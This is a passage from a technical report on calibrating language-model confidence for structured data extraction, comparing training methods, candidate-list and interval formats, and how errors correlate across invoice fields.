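If the model gets a question right in 35 of 50 attempts, each correct answer gets a confidence target of 0.85 and each wrong one gets 0.35. The average target is 0.70, which matches the success rate. The program then picks the same number of examples for each value from 0.00 to 1.00, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 1. The model learns the confidence numbers from all the examples but learns the reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, so it isn't trained to make mistakes.

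Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on mathematics. In the table, the familiar tasks are eight mathematics benchmarks, and the unfamiliar tasks are eight sets of general questions.

| Training | Familiar accuracy | Familiar AUROC | Familiar ECE | Unfamiliar accuracy | Unfamiliar AUROC | Unfamiliar ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.719 | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.799 | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.612 | 0.255 |
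| RLCR only | 65.3% | 0.824 | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.863 | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination did best on both calibration and ranking. CalibSFT also improved the average AUROC and ECE of four other reinforcement learning methods, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The gain with RLCR held across three random seeds.

CalibSFT alone is less dependable. On unfamiliar tasks it lowered ECE but made the confidence ranking worse than the untrained model's. On GSM8K, a set of easy school maths problems, the model was right 95% of the time, yet its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.31. Given that accuracy, nearly all of the error must be underconfidence, plausibly caused by the evenly spread confidence numbers used in training. Adding RLCR afterwards brought ECE back to 0.03.

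Even the combination remained badly overconfident on some unfamiliar questions. On PopQA, the model answered 21% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.32.

The training did stop responses from clustering on a few round numbers. On unfamiliar tasks, the three most common values made up 66% of responses after RLCR alone and 10% after the combination. A scale of 0.00 to 1.00 in steps of 0.01 also gave better results than a single digit from 0 to 9. Dai and Wang found that a coarser scale worked better for untrained models, so a fine scale may help only after a model has learned to use it.

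### A failed prediction on Gemma 3 4B

Cacioli tested a similar kind of fine-tuning and published the plan in advance, including the rule for deciding whether to continue. Cacioli hypothesized that training Gemma 3 4B on confidences derived from sampling would help its written number separate right answers from wrong ones on new trivia questions. Before training, the model gave nearly every answer a confidence of 95% or more, and the AUROC of these confidences was 0.554. A linear probe on the model's activations reached 0.805, so the activations contained information that the written number didn't reflect.

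The model answered each of 2,000 training questions ten times. Cacioli converted the number of correct answers per question to a percentage, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The plan also included a filter that kept a question only if the model's most common answer was right, to avoid teaching it wrong answers.

The prediction failed on 1,000 new questions. AUROC fell to 0.509, a loss of 0.052 in a paired comparison (95% interval 0.027 to 0.077). Accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, and 98.4% of the confidence numbers were now at the maximum. These results met the decision rule's criterion for stopping.

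Cacioli blames the filter. It kept all 963 of the 2,000 questions that the model had answered correctly in all ten attempts, and removed all 729 that the model had got wrong every time. At least 87% of the remaining 1,107 examples had a confidence of 95%, so the model could fit them well by always writing 95%. In the small-model experiment by Hager and colleagues, training on correct answers alone still gave a useful ranking. This supports Cacioli's explanation that the training set lacked low confidence numbers, which it needs even if it may not need wrong answers.

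Cacioli then made an unplanned second attempt, removing the filter and training on all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, compared with 0.701 for a score based on the entropy of the first answer token. A control run with the same percentages shuffled among the questions had an AUROC of 0.501, so the gain depended on attaching the right number to each question, not just on practising the format.

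The model now wrote almost only 5% and 95%, in nearly equal numbers. It was right on 22.3% of the answers marked 5% and on 77.1% of those marked 95%. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18, which Cacioli didn't calculate. The number had become a rough pass-or-fail label. Recalibrating it to 22% and 77% would make it match the model's accuracy, but nearly all answers would still get one of two values.

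The rescue is weaker evidence than the failure because Cacioli designed it after seeing what went wrong and ran it on one model with one random seed. Accuracy again fell by 7.5 points, so the training changed the answers as well as the numbers, and some of the gain may come from answers that are easier to judge. The paired comparison also gives a smaller gain (0.168) than the difference between the two AUROC values (0.220).

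Transfer to other tasks is uncertain too. On MMLU, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616 and accuracy from 54.2% to 77.4%. But the trained model answered in a different format, and the control run produced only 66 readable answers out of 498, too few for a fair comparison.

Cacioli describes the method as compressing ten samples into one response, and reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples themselves. That figure appears to be based on the number of correct samples rather than on how much the samples agree. A developer could measure agreement on a new invoice, but counting correct samples requires knowing the right answer.

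### Correctness or faithfulness

None of these methods trains the model to report its own answer distribution. In the European version of the Harlow invoice, for example, the model writes the same wrong date in every run, so the faithful number is 1.0. Suppose that 80% of unanimous answers in the labelled data for Uncertainty Distillation are right.

| Method | Number it trains towards beside the wrong date |
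|---|---|
| RLCR | 0 |
| Uncertainty Distillation | 0.80, as a phrase |
| CalibSFT | 0 |
| Cacioli's fine-tuning without the filter | 0.05 |

Uncertainty Distillation starts from the distribution of the model's sampled answers, and its recalibration step changes the target from faithfulness to calibration. Because it relies on sampling, it still gives every unanimous answer the same number, whether the answer is right or wrong. The other methods train on whether the model's answers to each question are correct, so they can teach the model to give low confidence to an error it always repeats. Whether the model will do the same for a new error of that kind depends on whether the error resembles those in training.

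Pres and colleagues nevertheless count calibration training as a form of faithful self-description, although it needs an answer key.

RLCR makes the numbers more consistent with one another. When a question has only one right answer, the confidences a model gives to different answers should add up to at most 1. Damani and colleagues found that after RLCR the totals were close to 1 on HotpotQA. On unfamiliar tasks the totals exceeded 1, but by less than after training that rewarded only correctness.

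### Records with many fields

All four experiments train open models with at most 8 billion parameters to give one confidence for one final answer, so they provide no direct evidence about records with a confidence number beside every field. Hager and colleagues suggest that their method could attach different confidences to several claims in one response, but they leave testing this to future work. Wang and colleagues cite LoVeC, which trains models to write confidences in long-form text. This is closer to filling in a record, but the text doesn't follow a fixed schema. Kumar's invoice study did test a written number for each field, but it didn't train the model to write those numbers.

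In principle, the Brier reward is easy to extend to several fields, since a program could add up z − (c − z)² over them, but the usual algorithm gives each response a single reward and applies it to every token. Suppose two Harlow records have every value marked 0.95. The first has three right values and one wrong one and gets a reward of 2.09, while the second has two right and two wrong and gets 0.19. Training would make everything in the first record more likely, including the 0.95 beside its wrong value. Over many records the correct signal should still emerge, but more slowly as the number of fields grows. Scoring each field separately and applying each score only to that field's tokens would be more precise.

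Such training would also need a reliable way to check each value. Damani and colleagues marked HotpotQA answers by exact text match. On invoices, exact matching would mark a correct total wrong if its format differed from the reference, and the model would learn to write low confidence numbers beside such totals.

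## What one number per field cannot express

Suppose training worked perfectly, so that the number beside each date equalled the chance that the date was right. A reviewer could still lack something important, because two dates with a 0.6 chance of being right can be doubtful for very different reasons. The argument has three premises:

1. A field's answer distribution can take many shapes.
2. One number maps many of those shapes to the same value.
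3. The best response to a doubtful value can depend on the shape.

If all three hold, even a perfectly calibrated confidence field can leave out what the reader needs in order to act.

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question more than once. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 16 instruction-tuned models the same factual questions. The share of questions on which a model always gave the same answer ranged from 7% for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 71% for Gemma 3 27B. Answers probably vary less for invoice fields, since the value is usually on the page.

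The second premise is arithmetic, since a distribution over K values has K − 1 free probabilities and a confidence number fixes only one of them. One number is enough for a yes/no field, because 0.6 for yes implies 0.4 for no. It is also nearly enough when confidence is 0.99, because the other values share only 0.01. The argument therefore matters most for low-confidence values in fields with many possible answers.

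### Three dates marked 0.6

Three invented invoices illustrate the third premise. Each has a record that gives the date as 2026-04-03 and the confidence as 0.6. In this example, 0.6 is both the model's weight for 3 April and the true chance that 3 April is right.

- **The ambiguous date.** The page shows 03/04/2026. The model gives 0.6 to 3 April and 0.4 to 4 March.
- **The smudged date.** A stain covers part of the date. The model gives 0.6 to 3 April and 0.01 to each of forty other dates.
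- **The missing date.** The page has a delivery stamp from 3 April and possibly no invoice date. The model gives 0.6 to 3 April and 0.4 to "no date in the document".

For the ambiguous date, someone should ask the supplier which format it uses. For the smudged date, someone should reread the page, ideally from a better scan. For the missing date, the developer should let the field be null. Each remedy helps with only one of the three invoices. A better scan of the ambiguous invoice, for instance, would not show whether 03/04/2026 means March 4 or April 3.

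The missing date also shows how a schema can hide doubt. If the date field can't be null, the token probability of 3 April and the agreement among runs could both rise from 0.6 to 1.0.

A different single number doesn't solve the problem. Entropy is 0.97 bits for both the ambiguous date and the missing date, and

−(0.6 · log₂ 0.6 + 40 · 0.01 · log₂ 0.01) = 3.10 bits

for the smudged one.

| Date | Confidence | Lead over the runner-up | Entropy (bits) |
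|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| Smudged | 0.6 | 0.59 | 3.10 |
| Missing | 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

Entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities both distinguish the smudged date from the ambiguous and missing ones. But any score computed only from the probabilities must be the same for the ambiguous and missing dates, because each has one value at 0.6 and one at 0.4. They differ in which value has the 0.4, so the record can show the difference only if it names that value.

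### When the probability is enough

A developer could reply that the third premise fails in the systems most teams build, where the software either accepts a value or sends it to a person for review. Suppose a wrong date costs $20, a review costs $2, and the reviewer always finds the right answer. Accepting a date that has probability p of being right costs $20(1 − p) on average, which is less than $2 only when p is above 0.9. At 0.6, accepting costs $8 on average, compared with $2 for a review, so the software sends all three dates to review.

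For any fixed error cost E and review cost R, the software should accept a value when p exceeds 1 − R/E. The rival values do not appear in this formula, so nothing else about the distribution could change the decision. This reply is correct when those costs are fixed, and it covers much of what people use confidence fields for. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue for richer descriptions of uncertainty, but they accept that a calibrated number is better when another program will use it, because a program can easily compare a number with a threshold.

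But the reply assumes only two options, one price for every error and a reviewer who always succeeds.

When a team has more options, knowing the shape of the uncertainty has a measurable value. Suppose the team can look up the supplier's date format, order a better scan, or search the page for any invoice date at all. Each check costs 0.5 and settles exactly one of three equally common cases. A team that knows the shape picks the right check and pays 0.5 per date. A team that sees only a confidence of 0.6 does best to try the checks in turn, paying 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. Its average cost is 1.0, which is less than a full review but twice what the first team pays.

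If some errors cost more than others, the shape of the probability distribution matters even when the software can only accept a date or send it to a person. Suppose each day of error costs 0.4. The two readings of the ambiguous date are 30 days apart, and 3 April has a 0.4 chance of being wrong, so accepting it costs 0.4 × 30 × 0.4 = 4.8 on average. Suppose also that the forty alternatives to the smudged date are the twenty days before 3 April and the twenty days after it, which are on average 10.5 days away. Accepting that date costs 0.4 × 10.5 × 0.4 = 1.68 on average. If a review costs 2, the software should send the ambiguous date to a person and accept the smudged one, although both have a confidence of 0.6.

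A review may also not help. If the stain has destroyed the only copy of the date, a person can't read it any better than the model did. Lin and colleagues similarly argue that for agents that work through many steps, the chance of failure matters less than whether acting differently now would change the outcome. They call this quantity the intervention advantage.

Finally, people use the values for purposes the developer didn't foresee. An accountant may only want to know whether an invoice belongs to the first quarter. The 0.6 reported for each invoice isn't enough to calculate the chance that the page carries a first-quarter date, which is 0.40 for the ambiguous invoice, 0.18 for the smudged one (18 of the forty rival dates fall in March), and 0 for the one with no date.

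### Several correct answers

When a question has more than one right answer, as with the earlier invoice that lists two telephone numbers, the probability the model gives a value does not equal the chance that the value is right. This report has so far treated the two as equal.

Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, measure the effect on 12,000 questions. A typical question asks for one person who received a given award between two years. By changing details such as the years, they produced questions with one, two, four or six correct answers from the same template. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, in percent:

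| Measure | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 61.7 |
| Written confidence | 94.8 | 92.3 |
| Written confidence when asked for several candidates | 81.9 | 56.9 |
| P(True) | 79.2 | 75.4 |
| Sampling agreement | 51.3 | 35.9 |

Accuracy rose because more of the possible answers were correct, yet every confidence score fell. Written confidence fell only slightly, but this doesn't count in its favor because it was so high throughout. Sampling agreement fell by 15 points, compared with about 6 for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger model having learned more of the correct answers and alternating among them.

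The scores also ranked answers less well when the test mixed questions with different numbers of right answers. The AUROC of sampling agreement fell from 0.802 on single-answer questions to 0.753 on the full mix. For written confidence from a list of candidates, it fell from 0.607 to 0.484, slightly worse than chance. The questions are formulaic and the models date from 2024, so the exact figures may not carry over, but the cause is structural. A model that divides its weight evenly among four right answers can give each at most 0.25.

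The paper's remedy adds up the probabilities of all the sampled answers instead of using only the leading answer's probability. The total is high when the model has a few strong candidates and low when it has many weak ones. This method did slightly better than agreement on the full mix of questions, with an AUROC of 0.767, and about as well on single-answer questions.

Adding up the candidates' probabilities would be risky for invoices. An invoice that covers two purchase orders may have two right values for one field, and a sum near 1 would be fair. But the ambiguous date also has two strong candidates whose probabilities sum to 1, and at least one of them must be wrong. Because the probabilities are the same in both cases, only someone who knows what the field means can tell whether the candidates are all acceptable or mutually exclusive. That information belongs in the schema, where a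 field that may have several right values could be a list.

### Documents that disagree

The argument based on the shape of the model's answer distribution depends on the model's uncertainty appearing somewhere in that distribution, which may not happen when documents contradict each other.

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six open models 920 yes/no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. They measured confidence as the larger of the token probabilities for YES and NO, after rescaling the two to sum to 1. Then they swapped the order of the pages and asked again.

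Swapping the pages changed the answer on 11.4% to 25.2% of questions, depending on the model. All six models were more accurate with the correct page first, by 11 points on average, although the gap was too small to be statistically reliable for the newest model, Qwen 3.5 9B. Average confidence fell by 0.011 when the incorrect page came first, far less than accuracy did.

When Qwen3 8B was asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, it answered YES with a confidence of 1.000 if the correct page came first, and NO with a confidence of 1.000 if the incorrect page came first. The documents conflicted, but the probabilities in each run showed no sign of it. A list of weighted candidates would have been just as misleading, because one number already describes the whole distribution for a yes/no field.

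Running the model twice, with the pages in opposite orders, shows whether its answer depends on page order, which a single run cannot show. Averaging the two runs gives 0.5 for the cholesterol question, and whenever a yes/no answer flips, exactly one of the runs must be wrong. A developer could run the same test on a file that contains an invoice and a later correction. The test finds a conflict only when the order changes the answer. If the model follows the wrong document in both orders, the two runs agree and the test misses the error.

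Han and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate the risk r that an answer is wrong despite high confidence. The classifier uses the model's confidence and numerical summaries of the question and the documents. The final score is 0.5 times the confidence minus 0.5 times r. When the incorrect page came first and the system answered only about half the questions, choosing them by this score instead of by confidence alone raised accuracy by 10.4 points.

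This is still one number, so it supports the accept-or-review reply by showing that a better single score can take conflict into account. But the score needs labelled data and information from outside the answer. The test was also generous, because Han and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each arrangement of pages, and in practice nobody knows in advance whether the incorrect page comes first. A version they trained on drops in confidence instead of known errors was worse at finding errors than plain confidence.

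### Lists of weighted candidates

The simplest way to show the shape of a distribution is to write it down. The date field could hold several candidates with a weight for each, as some commercial classifiers already do for fixed labels. For the three invoices, the entries would be:

| Entry | Ambiguous | Smudged | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 March | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
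| Some other date | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| No date in the document | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Now every column is different, and each suggests its own remedy.

Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) tested this kind of answer, called Verbalized Probability Distribution, in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*. They prompted the model to reason, list every possible answer and give the answers confidences that add up to 1. For open questions, the list included "None of the above" to cover everything the model didn't name. They took the candidate with the highest confidence as the answer. They compared this method with asking for a single confidence and with asking for two guesses and a probability for each.

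| Model and format | AUROC, multiple choice | ECE, multiple choice | AUROC, open questions | ECE, open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, one number | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.679 | 0.277 |
| GPT-4.1, two guesses | 0.734 | 0.178 | 0.705 | 0.186 |
| GPT-4.1, full distribution | 0.760 | 0.136 | 0.718 | 0.100 |
| Qwen3 4B, one number | 0.658 | 0.425 | 0.645 | 0.630 |
| Qwen3 4B, two guesses | 0.655 | 0.393 | 0.640 | 0.570 |
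| Qwen3 4B, full distribution | 0.670 | 0.202 | 0.681 | 0.331 |

The full distribution did best in every column for both models, and accuracy hardly changed. For GPT-4.1 on multiple choice, AUROC rose from 0.648 to 0.760, a gain in ranking that recalibration could not have produced. For Qwen3 4B on multiple choice, ECE halved but AUROC rose by only 0.012. Most of that improvement may come from lower confidence numbers, since a model has less room to write 0.95 when its numbers must add up to 1. A team with labelled data could also lower the numbers by recalibrating them.

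Much of the benefit comes from requiring the numbers to add up to 1. Without this requirement, GPT-4.1's ECE on multiple choice rose from 0.136 to 0.223. JSON Schema has no rule for the sum of several numbers, so constrained decoding can't enforce the requirement, and the developer's code has to check it. The code could also divide each number by the total. In the experiment, this improved calibration on multiple choice but lowered GPT-4.1's AUROC on open questions from 0.718 to 0.674.

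Removing "none of the above" worsened Qwen3 4B's ECE on open questions from 0.331 to 0.501. An invoice schema needs two such entries, one for a value that the model hasn't named and another for a value that isn't in the document, because a single entry would merge the smudged date with the missing one.

A distribution takes more tokens than a single number, and a record with 20 fields would need 20 distributions. Asking for one can also reduce accuracy. On OlympiadBench, a set of hard competition problems, it cut Qwen3 4B's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0% and worsened AUROC and ECE. Wang, Ma and Liu suggest that this is because a chain of mathematical steps leads to one result, leaving few plausible alternatives to list. Reinforcement learning with a Brier term, the RLCR reward, raised accuracy to 74.0%. The training also helped on open questions, where Qwen3 4B's ECE was then 0.093 with a distribution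 and 0.254 with a single number.

AUROC and ECE use only the number on the leading candidate, so they don't evaluate the rest of the list. The experiments show that listing alternatives can improve that number, but they are much weaker evidence that a model would assign the 0.40 to 4 March rather than to some other date.

### Whether a model can describe its own distribution

Kirchhof and colleagues tested models' descriptions of their own uncertainty, with mostly negative results. They asked models to summarise all the answers they might give and how likely each one was, then compared each summary with 50 answers from the same model.

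The comparison uses a further answer from the model with one word removed. A second model guesses the missing word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. If the summary contains the same information as the answers, both guesses should have the same probabilities. The score is the distance between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better. In 93% of test cases, a known good summary scored better than a version that left out some possibilities or details. The score also agreed with a panel of human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with one another.

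| Output from Qwen 2.5 72B | Distance (thousandths) |
|---|---|
| Its single most likely answer | 91 |
| A summary of possible answers | 94 |
| Reasoning, then a summary | 96 |
| A summary of 20 sampled answers | 84 |

When the model described its uncertainty unaided, the description matched its real distribution less closely than its plain answer did. Across the 16 instruction-tuned models, no unaided summary beat the plain answer by more than 0.002, and some of the Gemma models did far worse. Four reasoning models did no better. Kirchhof and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on 10,000 good summaries. The score improved on the training questions but not on new ones, which suggests that the model had memorised particular summaries.

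They then looked at what was going wrong in the Qwen 2.5 72B summaries written after reasoning. The summary offered several possibilities in about 85% of cases when the model's sampled answers differed, but it still did so in about two-thirds of cases when they all agreed. The number of options listed is therefore a weak guide to whether the model would vary its answer. A list beside an invoice date might include 4 March because the model would write that date in some runs, or because texts about dates often mention that the day and month can be swapped.

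An unfaithful list can still be useful. An automated judge found the correct answer in 71.3% of the plain answers, 74.1% of the summaries written after reasoning and 76.0% of the summaries of samples. If 4 March is the right date, seeing it helps a reviewer even if the model would never have given it as its answer.

Sampling first and summarising afterwards did work. On average, 20 samples and a summary took 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.6 for a plain answer. The samples can run in parallel, so the difference in time understates the extra compute. In a record, the summary step is often unnecessary, because a program can count the sampled dates and write each date's share into the candidate list. Such a list matches the answer distribution as closely as the number of samples allows. Like any score based on sampling, it misses mistakes that the model repeats in every run.

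### Sets and intervals

A field could also give a range or a set of values, with a promise about how often it contains the right one. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets from labelled data. Suppose a team has 99 checked invoices with a candidate list for each. To get sets that contain the right date 90% of the time, the program

1. looks up the weight that each list gave to the correct date,
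2. sorts these 99 weights and takes the tenth lowest as a cutoff, and
3. for each new invoice, returns every date whose weight is at or above the cutoff.

The guarantee holds on average if the new invoices are like the checked ones, but not separately for ambiguous dates or for one supplier.

With a cutoff of 0.05, the set for the ambiguous date contains 3 April and 4 March, and the set for the missing date contains 3 April and "no date". The set for the smudged date contains only 3 April, because each of the forty alternatives falls below the cutoff. That set looks the same as the set for a perfectly clear date, although 3 April has only a 0.6 chance of being right. A set can therefore leave out many weak alternatives even when their combined probability is substantial.

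An interval has the opposite strengths. For the smudged date, "between 14 March and 23 April" describes the doubt well. For the ambiguous date, an interval from 4 March to 3 April would include 29 days that fit neither reading. For the missing date, no interval can express the possibility that none exists. Intervals are better suited to blurred amounts and measurements than to values with two distinct readings.

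Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci want answers to extend such sets by stating why the model is uncertain and what would resolve the uncertainty. Their position paper proposes this as a research direction and reports no experimental results.

### Stated reasons

A short text field beside the value could hold the reason for doubt. For the ambiguous invoice, it might read "day and month could be swapped; the supplier's country would settle it". A reviewer could then go straight to the easiest check, which neither a number nor a set can identify.

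Models could easily write such text without having detected anything. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci warn that the listed possibilities must reflect the model's own state and not just "common lists of possibilities" from similar examples in training. In one older test they cite, the best model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, recognised ambiguous questions with only 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Current models may do much better.

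However, a reason can be useful even if it didn't cause the number beside it, because it is also a claim about the document. Code can confirm that the day and month in 03/04/2026 are both 12 or lower, and a person can check the scan for a stain. A false reason takes the reviewer a little time to check but reveals something about the model, whereas the reviewer can't tell whether a 0.6 is accurate by looking at it.

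### What an overseer could check

The formats differ in how much someone can verify from a single record and how much requires labelled records or further runs.

| Format | From one record | From many labelled records | From repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | Only that it is in range | Calibration and ranking | Whether it matches the model's agreement with itself |
| Candidate list | Whether the weights add up to 1 and each candidate fits the page | How often the right value is listed, and how often a candidate with a given weight is right | Whether the listed rivals are ones the model actually writes |
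| Set or interval | Whether its members fit the page, and how wide it is | Whether it contains the right value as often as promised | Whether its limits are stable |
| Stated reason | Whether the page has the feature it describes | Whether values with that reason are wrong more often | Whether the same reason recurs |

Each format can also score well without being informative. A model can report its overall accuracy as the confidence for every record. It can also give an interval that covers the whole year, or a list of every date, and always include the right one, so an overseer has to record size as well as coverage. Kirchhof and colleagues note that a summary made by pasting in all 50 sampled answers would probably score very well but be useless to a reader, and they recommend reporting length alongside the score. A stated reason is similarly uninformative if it fits any page, such as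 "the document may be unclear". An overseer can discourage such reasons by requiring the model to cite a place on the page for each one and name the check that would settle the doubt.

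## How errors in one field depend on errors in another

The chance that a whole record is right depends partly on whether its fields tend to be wrong together. Confidence numbers, candidate lists and stated reasons each describe one field at a time, so they don't determine that chance.

A record might have ten fields, each with a 0.95 chance of being right. That 0.95 is a marginal probability, meaning it applies to one field regardless of the others. The chance that all ten are right is a joint probability. If errors are independent, it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If they are not, it can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95.

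To derive these limits, write pᵢ for the chance that field i is right. A record is wrong if at least one field is wrong. The chance of that can't be smaller than the largest 1 − pᵢ, because an error in that field alone spoils the record. It also can't exceed the sum of all the 1 − pᵢ, which counts a wrong record once for every wrong field in it. So

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all right) ≤ min pᵢ.

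Suppose 100 records each have ten fields with a confidence of 0.95. If that confidence is accurate, each field is wrong in five records, which makes 50 wrong values in total. The number of records with no errors can be as high as 95, if the wrong values all fall in the same five records, or as low as 50, if each falls in a different record.

The range is narrower when there are few fields. If the Harlow record's four numbers are read as probabilities, the chance that the whole record is right is between 0.82 and 0.92, and it is 0.83 if errors in the fields are independent.

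For two fields, knowing the correlation ρ between their outcomes is enough to find the joint probability. Lin and colleagues give the formula for two steps taken by an agent, and it applies equally to two fields:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two fields each have a 0.95 chance of being right, a correlation of 0.5 between their errors raises the probability that both are right from 0.903 to 0.926. With more than two fields, the correlations between pairs don't determine the probability that all are right. Suppose the vendor and the date are each right half the time, independently, and the total is right exactly when the other two are both right or both wrong. Every pair of fields is then uncorrelated, but all three are right 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% that independence predicts.

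### Field accuracy and record accuracy

Goh and Mueller report field accuracy and document accuracy for the benchmark on which they tested CONSTRUCT, their scoring method. A document counts as right only if every field is right. The table gives GPT-5's results, with document counts from Cleanlab's dataset list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. The last column is the field accuracy raised to the power of the number of fields.

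| Dataset | Fields | Documents | Field accuracy | Document accuracy | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial entities | 7 | about 2,120 | 0.949 | 0.700 | 0.69 |
| Personal data | 56 | 100 | 0.979 | 0.460 | 0.30 |
| Insurance claims | 4 | 30 | 0.767 | 0.300 | 0.35 |
| Data tables | 7 or 8 | 100 | 0.956 | 0.760 | 0.73 or 0.70 |

The field counts match the printed examples except for the data tables, where the text says seven fields and the example has eight.

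On financial entities, independence predicts document accuracy almost exactly for GPT-5 and the other four models in the benchmark. On personal data, GPT-5 got far more documents entirely right than independence predicts. With 100 documents the standard error is about 0.05, so the gap is about three standard errors. The other models were also above the prediction, by 0.10 to 0.14, but they read the same documents, so their results aren't independent confirmation. The insurance and data-table results are too imprecise to show whether independence holds for GPT-5.

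The likely explanation is that errors cluster in the same documents. GPT-5 got about 118 of the 5,600 personal-data values wrong, and these errors fell in 54 documents, an average of 2.2 in each. If the errors were independent, they would have spread over about 70 documents, with an average of 1.7 in each.

The calculation assumes that every field is equally accurate. This is surely false, since a field such as the Litecoin address is empty in most documents and easy to get right. But for the same average accuracy, unequal accuracies can only lower the prediction under independence. If two fields have average accuracy m, with one higher by d and the other lower by d, the product is (m + d)(m − d) = m² − d², which is largest when d is 0. The same holds for 56 fields. So 0.30 is the highest value possible under independence, and the real gap is probably larger.

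Errors can cluster without one causing another. If half the documents were so easy that every field was right, and errors in the other half were independent with a field accuracy of 0.958, average field accuracy would still be 0.979, but document accuracy would be 0.55. A mixture of easy and hard documents could therefore explain the whole gap.

A single misunderstanding can also cause several errors. In one of Goh and Mueller's examples, the instructions were to leave the minimum and maximum of a text column empty, but GPT-4.1 mini put the same identifier in both. Output that software can't parse as JSON is the extreme case, because every field in the record is lost. In *Uncertainty-Aware Structured Data Extraction from Full CMR Reports via Distilled LLMs* (2026), a study of heart MRI reports, the open model GPT-OSS-20B got 96.07% of variables right but only 49.09% of whole reports. Of its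 450 errors, 156 came from such output.

Clustering also means a set of checked values provides less evidence than its size suggests. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured this on values that Claude Sonnet 5 extracted from receipts and forms. Clustering roughly doubled the variance of the estimated error rate, so 1,000 checked values were worth about 500 independent ones. Gurram set thresholds meant to keep the error rate among accepted values at or below 10%. On receipts, the rate averaged 10.5% and exceeded the limit in half of the test splits. Under stricter guarantees, the system accepted 17.1% of values when values were treated as independent and 6.0% when only documents were, though the two guarantees limit slightly different error rates.

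### A wrong country and its matching currency

One error can also lead directly to another, because the model generates each value with the earlier ones in its context. Suppose the schema asks for the seller's country just before the currency, and Harlow Paper is an American firm that bills in US dollars. The page shows only a dollar sign. The model gives 0.6 to Canada and 0.4 to the United States. After "Canada" it gives 0.98 to CAD, and after "United States" it gives 0.99 to USD. Multiplying along each path gives the joint probabilities:

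| | CAD | USD | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 0.588 | 0.012 | 0.600 |
| United States | 0.004 | 0.396 | 0.400 |
| Total | 0.592 | 0.408 | 1 |

Greedy decoding writes Canada and then CAD, and both are wrong. The token probability of CAD is 0.98, but this is its probability given Canada. Over both countries, it is

P(CAD) = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.592.

A rule that accepts values at 0.95 or above would send the country to a reviewer and accept the currency. If the reviewer changed Canada to United States and left the currency alone, the record would contain a pair that the model gave a probability of 0.004. The software should recompute the currency, or at least its score, whenever someone corrects the country. A confidence written beside the currency could go wrong in the same way, since "Canada" is in context when the model generates it.

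*Unconditional Truthfulness* (2024) makes the same point about single tokens. Judging whether a token is correct requires its probability over all possible earlier text, which ordinary generation doesn't provide. Calculating this for a record would mean summing over every combination of earlier values, so the paper proposes learning an estimate of how each step depends on the one before.

The conditional number is the right one for computing the model's probability for the pair. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.98 gives exactly that probability, 0.588. Multiplying the two marginals, 0.6 and 0.592, gives 0.355, which is much too low.

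The chance of being right can be built up in the same way:

P(all right) = P(field 1 right) · P(field 2 right | field 1 right) · …

Each factor is a field's accuracy among records whose earlier fields are all correct. The product is exact however the errors depend on each other, but estimating it requires labelled records, and later factors are estimated from fewer and fewer of them. By the last of the 56 personal-data fields, fewer than half of GPT-5's 100 documents would remain.

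*From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) uses this product to argue against writing a whole record in one pass, and proposes checking each field before the next one can depend on it. For the Harlow invoice, checking the country against a supplier list might catch the incorrect "Canada" before the model wrote a currency. A check that only confirmed Canada was a valid country would miss the error.

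### Values that move together

Nested records offer the clearest evidence that one early choice can spoil several fields. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models a flat list of records and asked for nested JSON, for example with each student under the right class. The prompt contained every value and every rule, so the models did not have to interpret ambiguous text. In one test, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% of them in the right place.

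When a student ended up in the wrong class, the name and grade almost always moved together. Of the misplaced values that the researchers could trace to a unique destination, 98.6% had moved with the rest of their record. If each field had been misplaced independently, about 0.06 whole records would have moved, but 6,293 did.

Such errors are hard to detect with a per-field score, because each value is an exact copy of something in the input. If an invoice covers two purchase orders, a line item placed under the wrong order could still have the right description, quantity and price. Asking the models to verify each record's position before answering didn't eliminate the pattern.

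Zhang and colleagues got much better results by changing the task. They sorted the input into the order of the output and had the model write each record as a separate entry labelled with its full path, instead of nesting it. With both changes, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters got all 144 new synthetic outputs entirely right, up from 3. The inputs were clean lists, so the result applies to organising known values, not to extracting them from a messy page.

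### Scoring the record as a whole

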